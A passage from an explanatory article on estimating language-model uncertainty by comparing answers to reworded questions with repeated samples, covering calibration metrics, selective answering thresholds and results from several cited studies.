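The last three rows have the same share but different entropy. Entropy is highest in the last row, where A has the clearest lead over its rivals. Poor wordings often scatter a model's answers, so A may be more likely to be right in that row than in the tie with B. High entropy therefore doesn't always mean the leading answer is weaker.

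The drop from eight matches to four could also be chance. If wording made no difference, the four answers out of 16 that differ from A would all come from the reworded questions about 4% of the time.

With so few answers, small differences in the definition can noticeably change the score. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts the answer being scored as one of the matches, which would give "No" a score of 60% in the Jay-Z example. Gao and colleagues compare it only with the other answers, which gives 50%. For free-form answers grouped by meaning, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, the entropy over the groups, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses a simpler measure of confidence, the share of answers in the largest group.

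### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of correct answers, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 80% are right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, use three common measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by group size.
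- **The Brier score** is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose ten answers have a score of 100% and six of them are right, while another ten have a score of 50% and four are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 40 and 10 points, so the ECE is 25 points. The Brier score is 0.325 and the AUROC is 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

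AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every right answer scored 60% and every wrong answer 50%, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the scores would be badly calibrated. Some papers, including the main one discussed below, report AUROC as "calibration".

### Answering only when the answers agree

In selective answering, a program answers only when the agreement score reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. The two basic measures are coverage, here the share of questions answered, and the error rate among those questions.

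Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well disagreement works as a warning without deliberate rewording. Students on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models at a temperature of 1. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond with a threshold of 80% agreement.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority wrong, all questions | Questions above threshold | Majority wrong, above threshold |
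|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason | 79% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The larger model's answers agreed across wordings most often but were no more accurate. Declining to answer the 23% of questions below the agreement threshold lowered its error rate by only 4 points. The threshold lowered the error rate by 14 points for the small model prompted to reason, though that model answered a different selection of questions.

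An agreement threshold chosen for repeated samples doesn't suit answers to reworded questions, which usually agree less. Raj and colleagues measured how often pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions matched in meaning. For one GPT-3 model, 82% matched when only the temperature varied and 54% when the wording varied. The same threshold would therefore reject many more questions when used with rewordings, and the error rate could fall simply because fewer questions were answered. A fair comparison sets a threshold for each method so that both answer the same share of questions.

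Calibration figures can also hide low coverage. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes a method that uses five phrasings of a factual question and gives no answer if too few of the results match. It assigns unanswered questions a calibration error of zero, so a stricter matching rule could improve the figure just by leaving more questions unanswered.

Choosing a threshold takes more graded questions than one might expect. If five of 100 answers above the threshold are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

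### Twelve answers over one to six rewordings

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of disagreement with the total number of answers fixed at six or 12. They used the first 1,000 questions from each of two factual sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and repeated each experiment five times. They scored disagreement by the total variance of the answers' embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5, multiplied by 100.

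| Question set | Answers | 1 rewording | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 84.3 | – | 84.9 |
| | 12 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 68.9 | – | 69.6 |
| | 12 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

Spreading the answers over more rewordings made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Six answers spread over six rewordings did slightly better than 12 answers to one. The standard deviation between repeats was mostly around 1 point, so the gains from using six rewordings instead of one are probably real, but the difference between four and six on TriviaQA may not be.

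The gain also depended on the choice of score. With six answers, semantic entropy rose from 75.6 to 80.3 on TriviaQA and from 60.2 to 62.0 on Natural Questions. Ordinary entropy, which can treat two phrasings of one answer as different, showed no gain on Natural Questions.

For the column for one rewording, Cox and colleagues resampled a randomly chosen rewording instead of the original question. A user would want a comparison with resampling the original, and the gain over that could be larger or smaller. Rewording did not lower accuracy in their tests, whereas the gains from changing the temperature came with lower accuracy.

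They also tested Llama 2 7B before and after chat training. With 12 answers, going from one rewording to six raised the chat version's AUROC from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The version without chat training gained less than a point on either set. This fits the idea that chat training can make a model's answers to one wording too uniform to reveal its uncertainty.

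Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They estimate the share of variance due to wording as

$$\rho = \frac{U_e+\epsilon}{U_t+2\epsilon}$$

where $U_e$ is the variance between wordings, $U_t$ is the total variance and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. When all the answers match, both variances are zero and the formula gives 50%. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that is often unanimous gets a high value whether or not it is sensitive to wording. The chat version's higher values may partly reflect this.

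### Other comparisons

Results for older and smaller models were less consistent. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tested three models on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, using ten rewordings per question. Their main comparison is with a single answer assigned 100% confidence, which any useful score would beat. They also compared random sampling with and without rewording, using four styles of rewording. Rewording raised the AUROC in every case for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, but lowered it in every case for Llama-2-13B.

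Accuracy fell in all 36 of these comparisons. For Mistral-7B on the easier science questions, replacing words with synonyms raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.94 but lowered accuracy from 87% to 69%. A rewording that creates new errors can improve the AUROC if those errors come with scattered answers, because the scatter makes them easy to detect. Yang, Chen and Pitas suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

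One way to avoid this loss is to keep the answer to the original wording and use the rewordings only to score it. Gao and colleagues calculate

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $y_0$ is the original answer, $y_i$ is the answer to rewording i, s measures how similar two answers are, and $w_i$ is the similarity of rewording i to the original question. Across five models and four question sets, the method roughly halved the ECE on average compared with other scores, and the benefit levelled off at about five rewordings. However, they also tuned the temperature and often raised it above the original setting, so rewording doesn't account for the whole improvement.

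Wang and Zhang retested this method on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Every score used five answers and rated the same final answer, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. The closest alternative without rewording was SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated samples support the final answer. These are AUROC values averaged over four models and multiplied by 100.

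| Question set | Repeated samples (SelfCheckGPT) | Original and four rewordings (SPUQ) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| Average | 78.3 | 77.6 |

Rewording helped only on TriviaQA, one of the two datasets on which Cox and colleagues found a gain. It did worst on CoQA, perhaps because a question that depends on earlier conversation is hard to reword without that conversation. The two methods also compare answers in different ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewording.

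Asking the model to list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100% was a better use of five calls than either rewording or resampling. It gave an average AUROC of 77.1 with a single call and 82.5 when combined over five. Each version was scored on the answers it chose, but accuracy was about the same. This method is cheaper than rewording, so it is worth trying first for someone who only wants a warning.

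### Disagreement that doesn't mean an error

A faulty rewording can cast doubt on a correct answer. If seven sound versions of Nina's problem give 17 and the version without "each" gives 29, the score is 88%, and a rule requiring unanimity would reject the right answer. As calculated earlier, nearly half of all sets of eight GSM8K rewordings may contain a faulty one. Gao and colleagues' weights wouldn't help, because the faulty version is very close to the original and would probably get more weight than a sound version that rearranges the sentence. When one wording gives a different answer from all the others, that wording is worth checking first.

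Some disagreement is normal even after light rewording, as Yang and colleagues found with medical questions, so one answer that differs from the rest is weak evidence of an error.

Ambiguous questions cause a different kind of disagreement. "Who won Wimbledon in 2019?" has two good answers, Novak Djokovic for the men's singles and Simona Halep for the women's. If some rewordings lead the model to answer Djokovic and others Halep, the score is low even though the model knows both facts. The right response is to ask which event the user means. Repeated samples might miss the ambiguity if the model always assumes the men's event, and rewordings might miss it if they all add "men's".

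### Agreement on a wrong answer

Rewording a question cannot reveal an error that the model makes under every wording. TruthfulQA probably contains many questions that produce such errors. For six of the eight models that Raj and colleagues tested on it, correct answers matched each other across rewordings less often than answers overall. They concluded that consistency and accuracy were not correlated.

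Ding's data suggest that such errors are common on difficult questions. The students wrote their own prompts, so the instructions varied, though nobody deliberately reworded the questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question. Only two or three students tested each question on average, and they may have shared code, so the figure could be lower with more varied prompts.

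Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their position. Rewording a question without reordering its options would miss this bias, but reversing the options could expose it. Asking a different model could reveal other errors, but not all of them. In a small follow-up test, the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.
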